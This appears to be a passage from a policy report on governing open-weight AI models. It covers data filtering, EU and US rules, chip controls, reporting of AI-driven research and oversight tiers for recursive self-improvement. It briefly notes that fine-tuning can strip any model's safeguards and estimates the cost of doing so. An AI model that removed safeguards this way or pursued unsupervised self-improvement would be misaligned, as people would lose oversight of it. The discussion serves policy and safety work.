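A developer might try to make a model resist harmful retraining by removing dangerous material before pretraining, training the model to forget what it has learned, or choosing training methods that make later changes harder. Casper and colleagues consider filtering the data promising because it is hard to remove knowledge from a model once it has been learned. One filter needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best on a whole area of science, but it works poorly for attitudes such as a willingness to refuse. OpenAI used about half as much of some biological data for gpt-oss, and this made no clear difference to its biology scores.

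Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make doing so expensive. If more resistant safeguards made an attacker use a hundred times as many tokens, a $13,500 fine-tuning run on Kimi K3 would cost $1.35 million. That price would stop nearly all individuals and most university groups, but not a government or a well-funded start-up.

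Filtering training data is a poor way to prevent self-improvement. A developer could remove texts about making viruses and still sell a good programming model, but the knowledge needed to train an AI is mostly ordinary programming, mathematics and machine learning, and removing that would ruin the product. The protection also matters only once a protected model is well ahead of every unprotected one, because until then people can use a similar model without it.

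### Rules for developers in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation requirements, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training has taken more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. These duties also apply to foreign companies, including Chinese ones, that offer a model in the EU.

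The illustrative $20 million pretraining run, at $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, would fall just under the EU threshold, although post-training could push the total over it. California's threshold, set by a 2025 law called SB 53, is ten times as high. Thresholds like these cover companies that pretrain large models, but nearly no one who improves a model afterwards. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes legally responsible as its developer only after using a third as much compute as the original training. For the $20 million model, that would mean fine-tuning on 10 trillion tokens, 500 times as many as in Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples.

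As training methods need less compute, a fixed threshold also catches fewer of the models that reach a given level of ability. Developers who trail the leaders benefit most from this, because they reach that level later. The Commission can fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model from the European market, but neither step deletes copies that people have already downloaded. The duty to test before release is therefore much more useful for open weights than later penalties.

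In August the Trump administration completed a voluntary scheme for testing models with leading hacking abilities before release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that it covered only closed American models. The scheme therefore leaves out open models, even though their developers, unlike those of closed models, can't switch them off after release. In mid-October the rules were still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear which models they covered.

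The lag offers a partial defence of the exemption. If an open-weight model is six months behind closed ones, the government has probably already tested a closed model with similar abilities and knows roughly what to expect. But this defence fails when an open-weight developer specialises, as Z.ai did in finding software flaws, and tests of closed models don't show what people can do by retraining open weights. Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks, which seems the better position.

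Objections to going further mainly concern cost and competition from China. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that the Business Software Alliance sees benefits from open-weight models across industries, including cheaper AI. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push governments, universities and start-ups around the world towards Chinese models without slowing China. Testing need not have that effect if it is quick, but its cost would be a greater burden for a small developer than for Nvidia.

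Beijing could do more to restrict the release of Chinese weights than Washington can. In July it was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). Since most of the leading open-weight model families are Chinese, such a rule could greatly lengthen the open-weight lag. It would also leave the Chinese state and its companies with models that nobody else could inspect.

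### Chips, reporting and self-improvement thresholds

Governments can also control access to chips. On 16 November 2026, the United States announced limits on remote access to advanced American chips, meant to stop Chinese developers from training on machines they rent abroad (Associated Press, *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI*, 2026). The limits could slow companies such as MiniMax, which rents all its research compute, and so lengthen the lag, but they would hardly affect someone who rents eight chips for a weekend. The International Center for Law & Economics wants governments to drop ineffective export controls and keep a mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools spread widely.

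Reporting would cost less than restricting chips, and it is more valuable because open-weight models lag behind the leading ones. If a leading company reported that its AI had started to do most of its research, everyone else would have some months before open-weight models could do the same. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found that no such reporting system exists. Developers and chip companies don't regularly report how much research AI does, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. Companies will object that the figures help competitors, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report, but they could give the figures to a regulator in confidence. To cover people who use downloaded models, cloud companies would have to report large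 jobs too, which raises questions about their customers' privacy.

Regulators would also need to know which activities to worry about. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is working on this with developers. Through its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, it aims to produce shared guidance on risk thresholds, monitoring and when to raise an alarm, and it acknowledges that there is no consensus yet on how oversight should work. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Looking at configurations makes sense for open weights because the same downloaded model can be a harmless assistant on one computer and part of an unsupervised loop on another.

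A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), gives a more detailed version with five levels:

1. Ordinary help with research needs no extra rules.
2. Automatic improvement towards a fixed target needs isolation and records.
3. A system that forms its own hypotheses or changes a model's structure needs limited resources and outside tests.
4. A system that does most of the research needs a special licence and continuous audits.
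5. Nobody should develop full self-improvement without supervision.

Karpathy's Autoresearch would be at the second level. Athanor would be at the second or third, since its agents chose their own training methods and rewrote part of the training program. The commentary also recommends using separate systems to propose and evaluate changes, and having people approve every major change.

A frontier company could follow these rules and an auditor could check, but an individual with a downloaded model could ignore all of them except the limit on resources, which would still apply if the owner of the chips enforced it. Because open-weight models lag behind those of the leading companies, governments have time to try such rules on those companies first. Dean Ball objects in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that fear of self-improvement could produce policies that treat any use of AI to improve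 AI as a disease. That is a fair criticism of a blanket ban, but much less so of rules that allow ordinary AI assistance. Ball also supports laws worldwide to keep people in control of AI development.

### Agreements to slow the frontier

OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, and that discussions of international standards need to include open and closed models (Business Today, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favours continuing development with stronger safeguards and coordinating a slowdown when necessary. He also thinks companies' voluntary frameworks could eventually become mandatory standards with outside auditors (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*).

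If only closed developers agreed to pause, open-weight developers would soon narrow or close the gap. In a six-month pause, open-weight developers who started three months behind would catch up halfway through, and those who started seven months behind would be only a month behind at the end. The closed companies would expect this and be tempted to restart early.

A long pause has to include the large open-weight developers, most of which are in China. Their governments could inspect large data centres and forbid new releases above an agreed level. But people would keep the weights they already had and could go on improving them. GLM-5.3 needed no new base model, so an agreement that covered only pretraining would have allowed it. Enforcing one that also covered post-training would require monitoring jobs on a few hundred chips, which are much easier to hide and which universities and ordinary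 companies run every day.

Supporters of a pause can reasonably answer that it doesn't have to stop everyone. If the leaders and the largest followers stopped, small owners would lose their main source of new base models and much of the research they copy. Their progress would probably slow, and defenders could use the time to prepare. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) look for a course between fully open and fully closed AI. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* they count society's own preparations among the things that could make open weights safer. Repairing old software and improving the detection of new diseases would help against open-weight, stolen and closed models alike, and governments can start on both without any other country's agreement.
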